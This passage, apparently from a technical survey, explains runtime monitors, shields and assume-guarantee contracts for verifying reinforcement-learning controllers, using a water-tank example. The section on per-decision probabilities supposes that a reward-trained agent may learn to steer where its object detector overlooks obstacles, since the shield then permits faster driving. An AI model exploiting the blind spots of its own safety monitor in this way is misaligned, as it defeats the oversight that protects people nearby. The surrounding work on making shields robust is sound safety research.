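A monitor that rejects the agent's choice of 0.09 m/s acts before the valve moves, so it can send a different limit. A monitor that compares the motion with the model can act only after the water has flowed. Mitsch and Platzer prove a recovery theorem for each case. A forbidden action does no harm if the fallback controller replaces it in time. For a departure from the model, the theorem guarantees safety only if the fallback takes over the moment the departure begins, but a monitor that takes samples detects the departure later.

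How much can go wrong between readings depends on the size of the departure. Suppose the agent has set the highest permitted limit, 0.07 m/s, and the pump fails in the last second before the next decision. The level is 1.05 m when the pump fails and 0.98 m at the next reading. A reserve of 2 centimetres would have been enough, because a failed pump makes the level fall at most 0.02 m/s faster and the program detects the failure within a second. The loss from a burst pipe has no such limit, so no fixed reserve is certain to be enough. The original ModelPlex paper states that the fallback is provably safe only if the real plant's deviation from the model is bounded. Without a bound, the monitor still detects deviations at the sampling points, and the fallback then responds as early and as effectively as it can.

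Besides the monitors for the agent's actions and the observed motion, Mitsch and Platzer describe a prediction monitor, which tests whether the system will stay safe until the next cycle. For the tank, it could require h + T·(i − s) ≥ h_min + 0.02, which keeps the 2-centimetre reserve for a pump failure. At 1.5 m, this condition would reduce the largest permitted limit from 0.07 to 0.068 m/s.

A moving vehicle may need a sequence of emergency actions instead of a single one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that plans this sequence before a fault occurs. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. At every step it makes two plans, a normal one and an emergency one that ends in a set of states where the system can remain safely. Both plans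 must begin with the same action, so if a monitor detects a fault at the next step, the controller has already carried out the first action of the emergency plan and can continue with the rest.

The method is designed for faults in perception, such as a vision system that misjudges the vehicle's position. Its emergency plan relies only on measurements that don't pass through the faulty component, and it can guarantee recovery because the engine, brakes and physics still behave as the model describes. The tank's resilience contract works on the same principle and lets the agent choose full service only when there is enough water to survive a pump failure.

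Both methods need the fallback action to keep working. For the tank, the fallback is to close the supply valve. If the valve jams at 0.06 m/s and the town keeps drawing that much, the monitor can't detect a departure while the agent's limit stays the same. At the next decision, the tank is at 1.1 m and the agent sets the limit to 0.03. The level drops by 4 centimetres in the next second, although the model now allows a drop of only 1 centimetre, and the alarm sounds. Closing the valve is still the right command, but the jammed valve can't carry it out, and the level will pass the minimum less than two seconds later. The alarm could only have an effect if there were a second valve.

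## What can be guaranteed when sensing is learned or failures are random?

The tank's gauge has a known maximum error, so an engineer can build that error into the contract. Many agents have a camera instead. The contract for the highway car is a formula about the distance between two cars and their speeds, but a camera doesn't measure these directly. It produces a grid of brightness values, and even a grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 of them.

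A proof about the network then gets stuck. VerSAILLE requires the network's action to pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. For a network g that receives an image z instead of the state x, the requirement would be

for every state x and every image z that can show x: invariant(x) → monitor(x, g(z))

Nobody knows how to write "z can show x" as a formula. A car 20 metres away may be white or black, half hidden behind a lorry or lit by a low sun, and a poster of a car may produce almost the same pixels. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* concludes that it is difficult to define a correct vision system in general. It suggests starting with partial requirements, such as that objects don't vanish between two images or move in physically impossible ways. Even these are hard to verify, because tools for hybrid systems mainly suit models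 with few variables and tools for image networks don't account for how one image follows from another.

Shielding is easier than proving a property for all images, because a shield needs only the state that produced the latest camera image.

### An object detector in front of the monitor

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) put a second network, an object detector, between the camera and the monitor. The detector locates the objects that matter for safety. The monitor, derived from a verified dL model, checks the agent's proposed action against their positions. If the action fails the check, the program picks one of the permitted actions at random.

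The agent still learns from the whole image, so the detector can ignore everything that affects only the reward. In one test game, the agent has to collect Xs and avoid Os. The detector reports the positions of the agent and the Os, and the agent learns from the pixels that Xs earn points.

Hunt and colleagues trained the detector on images made from one picture of each object and one background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at random positions and angles, so it could generate as many training images as needed. For each small patch of an image, the detector estimates the probability that an object's centre lies there. It reports an object if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring patch has a higher one.

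Hunt and colleagues choose the replacement action at random to discourage the agent from choosing forbidden actions. As with the tank, a fixed replacement would give the agent no reason to avoid them. A random replacement has a less predictable result, which they expect the agent to avoid. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that, in an earlier version of the method, penalising the agent for every rejected action reduced performance and still didn't teach it to stay away from unsafe states. Penalties may therefore not be enough to train an agent to act safely without its shield.

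The table compares the shielded agent with an ordinary one. The figures are medians of at least four training runs, and the counts of unsafe actions cover all of training.

| Task | Reward, ordinary agent | Reward, shielded agent | Unsafe actions, ordinary agent | Unsafe actions, shielded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
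| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The last task rewards dangerous behaviour. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new mess appears in its place, which the agent can clean up for more points. The shield prevented this without reducing the agent's reward.

The guarantee depends on every detected position being within a known distance ε of the true one. The theorem establishes only that the detected positions are always safe. For the guarantee to cover the real objects, the engineer has to add a margin to the safety property. For example, if the detected positions of a car and an obstacle can each be off by 0.5 metres, the detected distance has to stay above 1 metre to rule out a collision.

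No margin helps if the detector misses an object completely. If it gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.49 and the threshold is just above that, the pedestrian is left off the list of objects, and the monitor permits anything that would be safe on an empty road.

The proof also assumes that detected positions move as the model allows. But a detector may place a parked car half a metre closer in one image than in the last, even though the model doesn't allow a parked car to move. Speed is an even bigger problem, because a program that calculates it from two distances measured 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error of up to 0.5 metres, can be wrong by 10 metres per second.

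The experiments hardly test the assumption about the detector, because each type of object always looks the same. They are good evidence that a shield works with a reliable detector, but they don't show whether anyone can build one reliable enough for a real road, which is a much harder question.

### Why a probability per decision is weak

Since nobody can prove an error bound for all images, an engineer might test the detector and report how often the bound holds. Suppose a camera reads the tank's level from a scale on the wall, and its error is at most 0.1 m with a probability of 0.999 at each decision. The agent decides every ten seconds, which makes 8,640 decisions a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that the bound holds all day is

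0.999^8640 ≈ 0.0002

or about 0.02 per cent. On an average day, the camera breaks the bound between eight and nine times.

A single wrong reading can be enough to let the tank fall to an unsafe level. If the level is 1.2 m but the camera reads 1.5 m, the program assumes a level of at least 1.4 m and permits a supply limit of 0.06 m/s. With an inflow of 0.02 m/s, the town can then draw the tank down to 0.8 m before the next decision.

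For the bound to hold all day with probability 0.999, the camera may break it only about once in 8.6 million decisions. Testing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 26 million independent decisions without a breach, or roughly eight years of operation.

Specifying a probability for a period of time is therefore more useful. Hampus and Nyberg's *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* gives the example of a system whose probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. If the tank's failures were independent, this limit would allow about 1.4 failures per 100 million decisions.

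Camera errors are not independent, because fog, low sun or dirt on the lens affects many images in a row. Suppose another camera also gives a bad reading 0.1 per cent of the time, but each bad reading is followed by another with a probability of 0.9. Its errors come in bursts that average ten readings.

| | Independent errors | Errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad readings per day | 8.6 | 8.6 |
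| Chance of a day without any | 0.02% | 42% |
| Chance of at least two in a row during a day | 0.9% | 54% |

If a single bad reading can cause an accident, the bursts are an advantage, because they leave more days free of errors. If the tank keeps enough water in reserve to withstand one bad reading but not two, the bursts make an accident about 60 times as likely.

Dependence between errors also weakens the case for a second camera. Two cameras with independent errors would both be wrong in one decision out of a million, but if fog causes most of the errors, both will usually be wrong at the same time. The errors can also depend on the agent. An agent trained for reward may learn to go where the detector overlooks obstacles, because the shield permits faster driving there. A test with a different agent might not reveal this.

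Whether or not failures are independent, the chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. This is why Feng and colleagues can divide their safety budget among many updates. For a camera that fails once in a thousand decisions, the sum for a day is 8.64, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a camera that fails once in a billion decisions, the sum is less than 0.001 per cent.

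### Contracts that hold with a probability

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a whole simulated run satisfies a contract. The tool describes the surroundings, such as roads, weather and other cars, in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. Each simulation of a scene produces a trace, a finite record with one state per time step. A trace satisfies a contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. Each bound has a confidence level, and at 99.9 per cent the method gives a correct bound at least 999 times out of 1,000.

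This probability can be high because the contract's assumption is often false. If a contract assumes dry weather and it rains in 99 per cent of the scenes, at least 99 per cent of the traces satisfy the contract, whatever the component does. This is the vacuity problem again, so readers need to know how often the assumption is true to interpret the probability.

The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof in Lean or an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with a probability of at least

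p₁ + p₂ − 1

For example, if the brakes work with probability 0.99 and the sensors with probability 0.95, both work with probability at least 0.94, because the failure probabilities add up to 0.06. This holds even if the brakes and sensors don't fail independently. The confidence levels are multiplied, which requires that the evidence for each component was obtained independently.

Proving success in some scenes and testing the others gives a stronger guarantee than running the same number of tests without a proof. If 3,000 simulations all succeed, the probability of success is at least 99.77 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence. If a proof already covers half of all scenes and the 3,000 simulations all come from the other half, the bound for all scenes rises to 99.88 per cent.

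Vin and colleagues applied this to an emergency-braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. They assume nothing about the camera's accuracy. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, so is the median, because at most one of the three readings can be off by more than that. This argument covers 35 per cent of the scenes, so the simulations could concentrate on the rest.

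After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound on the probability that the car kept its distance was 94.59 per cent, at 99.8 per cent confidence. Without the proof, the bound was 91.55 per cent, which the version with the proof had passed within 15 minutes.

In a second study, a drone had to fly along a wall in changing wind, using satellite positioning and a camera-based estimate of its own motion. The proof covered 53 per cent of the scenes, and eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing alone. Writing the Lean proofs by hand had taken significant time for the car, but for the drone, Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote them in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

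A bound of 94.59 per cent still allows the car to come too close in one run out of 18. More testing could not have raised the bound above 99 per cent, because Vin and colleagues assumed only a 99 per cent probability that the brakes work as specified. The true probability may be higher, but a regulator can't rely on that.

The study also avoids image processing, because its "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error. The method is good for making a system depend less on its camera, but it doesn't verify the camera. The results apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

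### Bounding the chance of ever failing

Simulations have to end, so they can't directly establish safety over unlimited time. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a certificate instead. It resembles a barrier function, but it allows for random disturbances. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state, such that

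1. V is never negative;
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state;
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1;
4. until the system reaches its target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step, wherever V is at most λ.

A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average. Suppose such a quantity depends on the system's state, is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Then the chance that the system reaches an unsafe state before its target is at most 1/λ. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't go into debt and never plays a game that favours him. His chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise he would win money on average.

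Suppose the tank starts at 1.5 m, the supply limit is always 0.01 m/s and the town draws all of it. In each ten-second interval, the pump fails with probability 0.2, independently of earlier intervals. The level rises by 0.1 m if the pump works and falls by 0.1 m if it fails. The target is a full tank at 2.0 m, and the first unsafe level is 0.9 m.

Let V be 1 at 1.5 m and double with every 10 centimetres that the level falls. At 0.9 m, V is 64. In each step, V halves with a probability of 0.8 and doubles with a probability of 0.2, so its average next value is

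0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8

times the present one. V therefore falls on average, and the chance that the tank gets down to 0.9 m before it is full is at most 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent.

The target is essential in this example. If the tank kept running indefinitely after it was full, the pump would fail eleven times in a row with probability 1, and the level would fall from 2.0 m to 0.9 m. If the agent closed the supply at 1.0 m, the level would never reach 0.9 m, however often the pump failed. When such an action exists, a worst-case contract gives a better guarantee than any probability. A supermartingale is useful when no such action exists or when the action's drawbacks are too great.

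Žikelić and colleagues divide a complicated task into stages, such as crossing one room after another, and train and certify a network for each. If each of ten stages succeeds with a probability of at least 0.98, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 0.82. They therefore also proved a tighter bound than 1/λ. They tested the method in a simulated environment with nine rooms and random disturbances.

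The method requires known equations of motion and a known distribution of disturbances. The disturbances must also be independent from one step to the next, and bursts of camera errors violate this condition. An engineer could in principle include the cause of a burst, such as fog, in the state, but would then need to know how often fog forms and clears.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

Without a model of the plant, one can still observe the trained agent. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) samples runs of a trained policy and records which ones violate a safety requirement. It uses these runs to construct two approximate barrier functions, one stricter than the other. Each marks a region of states from which violations are rare, and together they give lower and upper bounds on the probability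 of a violation, at a chosen confidence level.

States inside the larger region but outside the smaller one are "tentatively unsafe", because the agent hasn't encountered them often enough. A generative network produces more such states, and the agent trains on them in a second phase. This should make the agent more robust and bring the two bounds closer together. It is a sensible use of training time, since ordinary training rarely visits these states.

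The guarantee requires that the runs sampled in training are representative of those after deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this a trivial assumption, but they also list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety. The assumption can fail. For example, a statistical guarantee based on the first highway network's crash-free runs would have been correct for ordinary traffic but would not have applied to an emergency stop.

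### Which runs does a guarantee cover?

Two systems that are both "99 per cent safe" can have very different guarantees, depending on what the percentage refers to.

| Work | Runs covered | Duration | What would make the guarantee invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and colleagues | All runs in which every detected position is within ε of the true one | Unlimited | A missed or badly misplaced object |
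| Feng and colleagues | Random measurement errors, from any permitted start | Whole run | Errors that depend on each other |
| Vin and colleagues | Random scenes from a Scenic program | One finite simulation | Weather or traffic that differs from the program |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Random disturbances, from any permitted start | Until the target is reached | Disturbances with another distribution |
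| Prashant and Easwaran | Random runs like those sampled in training | One episode | Deployment in different conditions |

The choice of scenes can change a result a lot. Suppose a car keeps its distance in 99.9 per cent of dry scenes and 90 per cent of wet ones. If it rains in a tenth of the scenes, the overall figure is 98.9 per cent. In a town where it rains half the time, the figure for the same car is 95 per cent.

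An average over scenes can also be high when the system always fails in one kind of situation. With a bound of 94.59 per cent, the braking system might come too close every time it met a motorcycle in snow, as long as this happened in no more than about 5 per cent of scenes. A guarantee that holds for every permitted start rules this out.

### Combining worst-case proofs with statistics

Random failures affect both safety and performance, and the two can be analysed separately. The Münster group studied this in 2022 using a water distribution system whose pumps can fail, and in 2023 extended the approach to failures and repairs in Simulink models. For the safety proof, a hybrid contract lets components fail and recover at any time, so the proof covers the worst case and needs no failure rates. The contract then serves as a shield while an agent learns which of the permitted actions work best.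 In this step, failures and repairs happen at random times, and statistical model checking estimates the system's performance from many simulated runs.

For the tank, such an analysis might simulate 10,000 days and find that the town had full service for most of the day on 9,900 of them. The true proportion would be between about 98.8 and 99.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the real pump fails twice as often as the simulated one, this estimate is wrong, but the level still never falls below the minimum. Mistakes in the statistics can therefore leave the town with less service than expected, but can't make the tank unsafe. This is a strong argument for keeping the two analyses separate wherever a worst-case proof is possible.

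The drawback of this separation is that the contract contains no statistics, so an engineer who has analysed how often the pump fails can't put the result into a contract and reuse it when analysing the rest of the system. Blohm and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2024. They planned to translate Simulink models into stochastic hybrid automata, which are hybrid systems where events such as failures can happen at random times. Their first version covered only some types of block, and somebody had to connect the translated parts by hand.

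The earlier paper *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* defines probabilistic contracts for systems that move between discrete states with given probabilities, and explains how to refine and combine them. These systems have no differential equations, so they can't directly represent the water in the tank.

Several newer works come closer to what Blohm and colleagues wanted. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg list machine learning and "ghost objects", which a sensor reports although nothing is there, among the reasons contracts need probabilities. *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from members of the Münster group. According to Vin and colleagues, both works deal mainly with abstract theory rather than how to verify that a component satisfies its contract. ScenicProver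 fills part of this gap, but only for finite runs in discrete time. Feng and colleagues' shields keep the differential equations and the proof over unlimited time, but their probabilities concern measurements of unknown quantities, not pumps that break down at random.

There are several ways to put statistics into a contract, but none is established, and none of the tools described here combines random failures with a dL proof about continuous motion in a single contract. An engineer can already prove in dL that the tank is safe as long as the camera's error stays below 0.1 m, and separately estimate the probability that the error stays below that bound all day. The tank is then safe all day with at least that probability. This method counts every breach of the bound as an accident, although most breaches would do no harm in a tank that is nearly full. For the camera with independent errors,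 it would guarantee only a 0.02 per cent probability of a safe day, even if the tank almost never ran low.

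## Do contracts still work when several components learn?

A town may have several tanks, or a factory several robots, each with its own agent. One could try to prove them all safe as a single large system, but each added agent multiplies the number of joint states. A finite model with eleven water levels per tank has 121 joint states for two tanks and almost 1.8 million for six. Hybrid models have the same problem. Müller, Mitsch and colleagues (2018), in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*, point out that combining hybrid automata, another notation for hybrid systems, produces an automaton of exponential size.

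Learning adds another reason to verify components separately. If one proof covers six networks together, retraining any of them invalidates it. With a contract for each agent, only the retrained agent has to be checked again.

### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose two districts have tanks of the same size that fill from one water main. Agent 1 lets water into its tank at rate a and agent 2 at rate b, both in metres of tank level per second. The main can deliver 0.10 m/s in total, and its pressure collapses if the agents take more. The contracts give agent 1 a share of 0.06 m/s and agent 2 a share of 0.04 m/s.

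In general, let the contracts be (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). Proving the whole system safe from its parts takes three steps:

1. Each component satisfies its own contract.
2. The guarantees discharge each other's assumptions: G₂ → A₁ and G₁ → A₂.
3. Together, the guarantees imply safety: G₁ ∧ G₂ → safe.

If both agents stay within their shares unconditionally, there are no assumptions to discharge, and 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 completes the proof. But an agent may be unable to guarantee this. If agent 2 takes too much, the pressure drops, agent 1's tank runs low, and agent 1 must later exceed its share to catch up. Each agent might therefore promise only "if the other keeps its limit, I keep mine".

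These promises seem to pass all three steps, yet agent 1 can take 0.08 m/s and agent 2 can take 0.07. Both promises are still true, because the "if" part of each is false. In symbols, they are G₂ → G₁ and G₁ → G₂, which together require only that the agents either both keep their limits or both break them. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2023) describes the same problem for traffic lights. If every intersection is already congested, each controller satisfies its requirement, because the requirement applies only when neighbouring intersections are uncongested.

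One solution is to order the agents so that each relies only on those before it. Agent 1 could promise 0.06 m/s whatever happens, and agent 2 could rely on that. According to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), a 2024 shielding method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling needs such an order. Ordering doesn't help when each agent must rely on the other.

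The other way out is to put the promises in order of time. Kazemi and colleagues credit this argument to McMillan (1998). Write G₁(n) if agent 1 keeps its limit at decision n, and likewise for agent 2. The promises become

G₁(0) ∧ G₂(0), and for every n: G₁(n) ∧ G₂(n) → G₁(n+1) ∧ G₂(n+1)

Both agents start within their limits, and each promises to stay within its limit at the next decision if both are within theirs at the present one. If a limit were ever exceeded, both agents would have been within their limits at the decision before the first violation, so any agent responsible for that violation would have broken its promise. Agents that keep these promises therefore never exceed their limits. The assumption has to concern an earlier decision than the guarantee, because if both concern the same decision, the agents can again exceed their limits together.

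In continuous time, there may be no earliest violation. Suppose the valves can move at any instant, and each agent promises "if the other has kept its limit at all earlier times, I keep mine now". Both could keep their limits at time 0 and exceed them at every later time without breaking either promise. At 0.001 seconds, for example, agent 1's promise does not bind it, because agent 2 was already over its limit at 0.0005 seconds. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, and to every other time after 0.

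A sample time removes this problem for the valve settings, which stay fixed between decisions. Only finitely many decisions happen in any minute, so if any violated the contract, one of them would be the first. But water levels and positions keep changing between decisions, so a contract about them has to limit how much they can change before the next message or measurement.

### Component contracts in dL

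Müller and colleagues write such limits as contracts on the values that components exchange. With x for the new value, x⁻ for the one sent before it, and t − t⁻ for the time in between, there are three kinds:

| Contract | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | −R ≤ x ≤ R | A robot stays inside one room |
| Change | \|x − x⁻\| ≤ D | A requested speed differs by at most D from the last one |
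| Rate | \|x − x⁻\| ≤ S·(t − t⁻) | An obstacle moves at a speed of at most S |

With global contracts alone, a robot and an obstacle would have to stay in separate fixed regions. A rate contract lets both move anywhere, as long as the robot stays far enough from the obstacle to avoid a collision before its next measurement.

Their main example has three components: a remote control that requests a speed r, an obstacle at position o, and a robot at position p that moves along a line. The robot adopts the requested speed only if the obstacle is far enough away, and otherwise stops:

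```
robot      =  if (o − p > (r + S)·T) { v := r } else { v := 0 }

component  =  ( o⁻ := o; r⁻ := r; robot; t⁻ := t;
                {p' = v, t' = 1 & t − t⁻ ≤ T};
                o := *; ?(|o − o⁻| ≤ S·(t − t⁻));
                r := *; ?(|r − r⁻| ≤ D) )*
```

The robot's test is essentially the factory robot's contract with a minimum distance of zero. The last two lines replace the obstacle and the remote control with their contracts, so a proof about the robot doesn't need the obstacle's differential equation. The proof still needs a shared clock t. Without it, the model could combine a tenth of a second of the robot's motion with half a second of the obstacle's.

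An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that each component satisfies its contract. The engineer also proves that each connection is compatible, meaning that the sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption. An obstacle that guarantees a top speed of 1 m/s is compatible with a robot that assumes at most 1.5 m/s, but not with one that assumes at most 0.5 m/s. Müller and colleagues proved that if all components satisfy their contracts, all connections are compatible and the exchanged values agree at the start, then the combined system keeps every component's guarantees and safety property. In the example, the robot never touches the obstacle while driving.

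Components can safely rely on each other's promises here, because they receive new values at the end of a round and use them in the next. The proof is by induction over rounds, and its invariant combines those of the components. A program builds this proof automatically from the component proofs, and the core of KeYmaera X checks every step.

The compatibility check can also reveal a mismatch between components. Suppose the robot measures the obstacle's position every half second, with an error of up to 0.1 metres. An obstacle with a top speed of 1 m/s moves at most 0.5 metres between measurements, but it can seem to move 0.7 metres because both measurements may be off by 0.1 metres. The robot's original assumption allows at most 0.5 metres, so the compatibility proof fails until the engineer changes that assumption and the robot's controller.

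Müller and colleagues compared separate proofs with a single proof about the combined model:

| System | Separate components | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 3 minutes, automatic | 32 minutes, automatic |
| European Train Control System | 15 minutes, automatic | 4.3 hours, automatic |
| Robot and moving obstacle | 12 minutes, 31 manual steps | 15 minutes, 96 manual steps |
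| Adaptive cruise control | 13 minutes, 50 manual steps | 9 minutes, 131 manual steps |

The separate proofs needed fewer manual steps or far less time. Cruise control, however, took longer to check with contracts because its combined model was small and the contracts added variables. Each system had only two or three components, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works with dozens.

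None of these components learned, but the method doesn't require a fixed controller. The remote control's program is already an envelope that allows any speed request within D of the last one. A trained network could replace it, with a monitor checking that |r − r⁻| ≤ D.

The method has two limitations that matter for the tanks. Components cannot share variables that change, so the method can't directly describe two tanks joined by an open pipe, where each level continuously affects the other. The theorem also doesn't show that each component always has a permitted action, so engineers still have to prove this separately.

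Whether a component has a permitted action can depend on what the other components send. In the train example, a control centre tells a train to drive no faster than d from point m onwards. A new instruction must satisfy (d⁻)² − d² ≤ 2b(m − m⁻), where d⁻ and m⁻ are the previous values and b is the train's braking deceleration. If b is 1 m/s² and the speed limit falls from 40 to 20 m/s, the new point must be at least 600 metres beyond the old one. The centre thus guarantees that its instructions never require the train to brake harder than it can.

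### Training agents under each other's promises

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, study teams whose members have different abilities. Like Kazemi et al. and Adalat et al., they model the world with finitely many states and discrete time steps. None of the three works proves anything about motion between steps.

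| Work | Guarantee | Comparison with a central shield |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | Lower bound on the probability that all agents succeed | No shield; agents see less than a central controller, so they can at best match it |
| Adalat and colleagues | Certain safety in the model | Permits fewer combinations of actions, but needs no central control at run time |
| Klukas and Neary | Estimated probability of success | No shield, so no comparison |

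Kazemi and colleagues train each agent in a game against an opponent that controls the agent's neighbours. The opponent may do anything that fits a coarse model of those neighbours, and the agent maximises its worst-case probability of success. The agent observes only each neighbour's progress on its task, such as whether an intersection is congested, not the position of every car.

Multiplying the intersections' worst-case success probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole network succeeds. With nine intersections at 0.99 each, the bound is about 0.91. To guarantee 0.99 for the whole network, each intersection would need about 0.999. The worst-case probabilities come from a learning algorithm that finds the true worst case only in the limit, so after finite training they are estimates.

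Kazemi and colleagues applied the method to a grid world, room temperatures in a building, and traffic signals. Agents with identical surroundings can share one policy, so the amount of training doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. The bound is cautious because it assumes a worst-case opponent, but finding the best policies for agents with limited information over unlimited time is undecidable, so no exact method works in general.

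Klukas and Neary use contracts to divide a task. In one maze, a knight, a king and a rook move as in chess and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. Each contract specifies an event, such as pressing the blue plate, with a time limit and a required probability of success, and any piece that meets the contract can do the job.

After 0.94 million training steps, the king pressed the yellow plate in only 1 per cent of tests. The algorithm switched to another route and gave some jobs to different pieces. After 2.75 million steps, the six events on the new route had estimated success rates between 0.98 and 1, which multiply to about 0.96. In three other grid worlds, the teams passed every final test after each of five training runs. In a pilot measurement, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

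Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified lower bounds. Their contracts concern finishing the task rather than avoiding harm, so a component that slips into the maze's lava only lowers the success rate. Circular promises can't arise, because only one event is in progress at a time and idle agents are assumed not to interfere. These conditions exclude the two tanks, which draw on the main at the same time.

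### What fixed shares cost

Suppose agent 1 requests only 0.02 m/s and agent 2 requests 0.07 m/s. The main could supply the total of 0.09 m/s, but agent 2's contract limits it to 0.04 m/s. Agent 2 therefore gets 0.03 m/s less than it requested, while agent 1 leaves 0.04 m/s of its share unused. A central shield with access to both requests would permit them.

Some of this loss is unavoidable when agents choose at the same time without communicating. Each agent then has its own list of permitted actions, and every combination from the lists has to be safe. On a graph of a against b, the safe combinations form a triangle, while a pair of fixed shares permits only a rectangle inside it. Shares of 0.06 and 0.04 cover 48 per cent of the triangle, and no division covers more than half. The best division covers 22 per cent of the safe combinations with three agents and 9 per cent with four.

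Many of the lost combinations may be useless, so Adalat and colleagues look for contracts that keep the most rewarding actions. In their simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1, which is the best outcome when the reward favours it. For the main, shares of 0.02 and 0.08 would similarly let agent 2 have its 0.07.

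Their method certifies all promises in a contract at once, so agents may rely on each other in a circle. It removes unsafe states step by step, as Alshiekh and colleagues do to compute a single shield, but it works on the joint model, extended with a record of whether each promise still holds. A state remains only if no promise has failed and each agent can be given a list of actions such that every combination of one action from each list leads only to remaining states. The contract passes if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the safety rule.

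This computation still covers the entire joint model and adds a record for each agent, so it can be larger than the computation for a central shield. The advantage comes later, when each agent needs only its own list. As a separate condition, each agent must be able to work out its list from its own observations.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The safety rule requires the runner to always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner therefore has to stay out of the doorways unless a contract requires both holders not to leave their plates early.

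For three of the six tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where such shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a central shield. Finding the contracts required searching a limited list of candidates. For a line of three cars, 22 of 12,001 passed. The list may omit a useful contract, in which case the agents remain safe but earn less reward than they could.

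### Changing the shares

The two districts could also renegotiate their shares. If the contracts use symbols c₁ and c₂ for the shares, with c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0.10, one dL proof covers every fixed division. A new division then needs no new proof that the main is safe, but it does need three other checks.

Each agent must still have a permitted action. Suppose agent 1's tank is at its minimum level and the hospital draws 0.03 m/s from it. If agent 1 gives up so much that its share falls to 0.02, it can't both stay within its share and keep the tank at the minimum level. Before agreeing, it needs to check the new share against the current water level, as the control centre does for the train's brakes.

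The agents must also keep the new limits. A shield can use the new number directly, but an engineer has to redo a proof that agent 1's network never takes more than 0.06 m/s if the agent's share becomes 0.04. To avoid this, the engineer could make the share an input of the network and verify the network for all permitted shares in advance.

Finally, the change in limits has to be safe. Suppose agent 1 gives 0.02 m/s to agent 2. If agent 2 raises its limit before agent 1 has lowered its own, they may take 0.12 m/s together until agent 1's next decision. Agent 1 therefore has to reduce its intake and confirm this before agent 2 increases its own. If the confirmation gets lost, some water stays unused but the main is safe. The invariant is that the limits in force never add up to more than 0.10 m/s, even while a message is in transit.

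Adalat and colleagues let agents switch to another certified contract only between episodes, and only if the next episode starts in a state that the new contract covers. Water mains and roads do not run in episodes, and a state that is safe under one contract may be unsafe under another. Suppose two cars 5 metres long drive at 20 m/s, 10 metres apart from front to front. The car behind can brake at 3 m/s², and the contract of the car ahead limits its braking to the same rate. If the car ahead switches to a contract that allows braking at 5 m/s², the front-to-front distance has to be at least 31.7 metres. The old limit must stay in force until the cars are that far apart, and someone has to prove that the car behind can reach that distance while the limit still holds.
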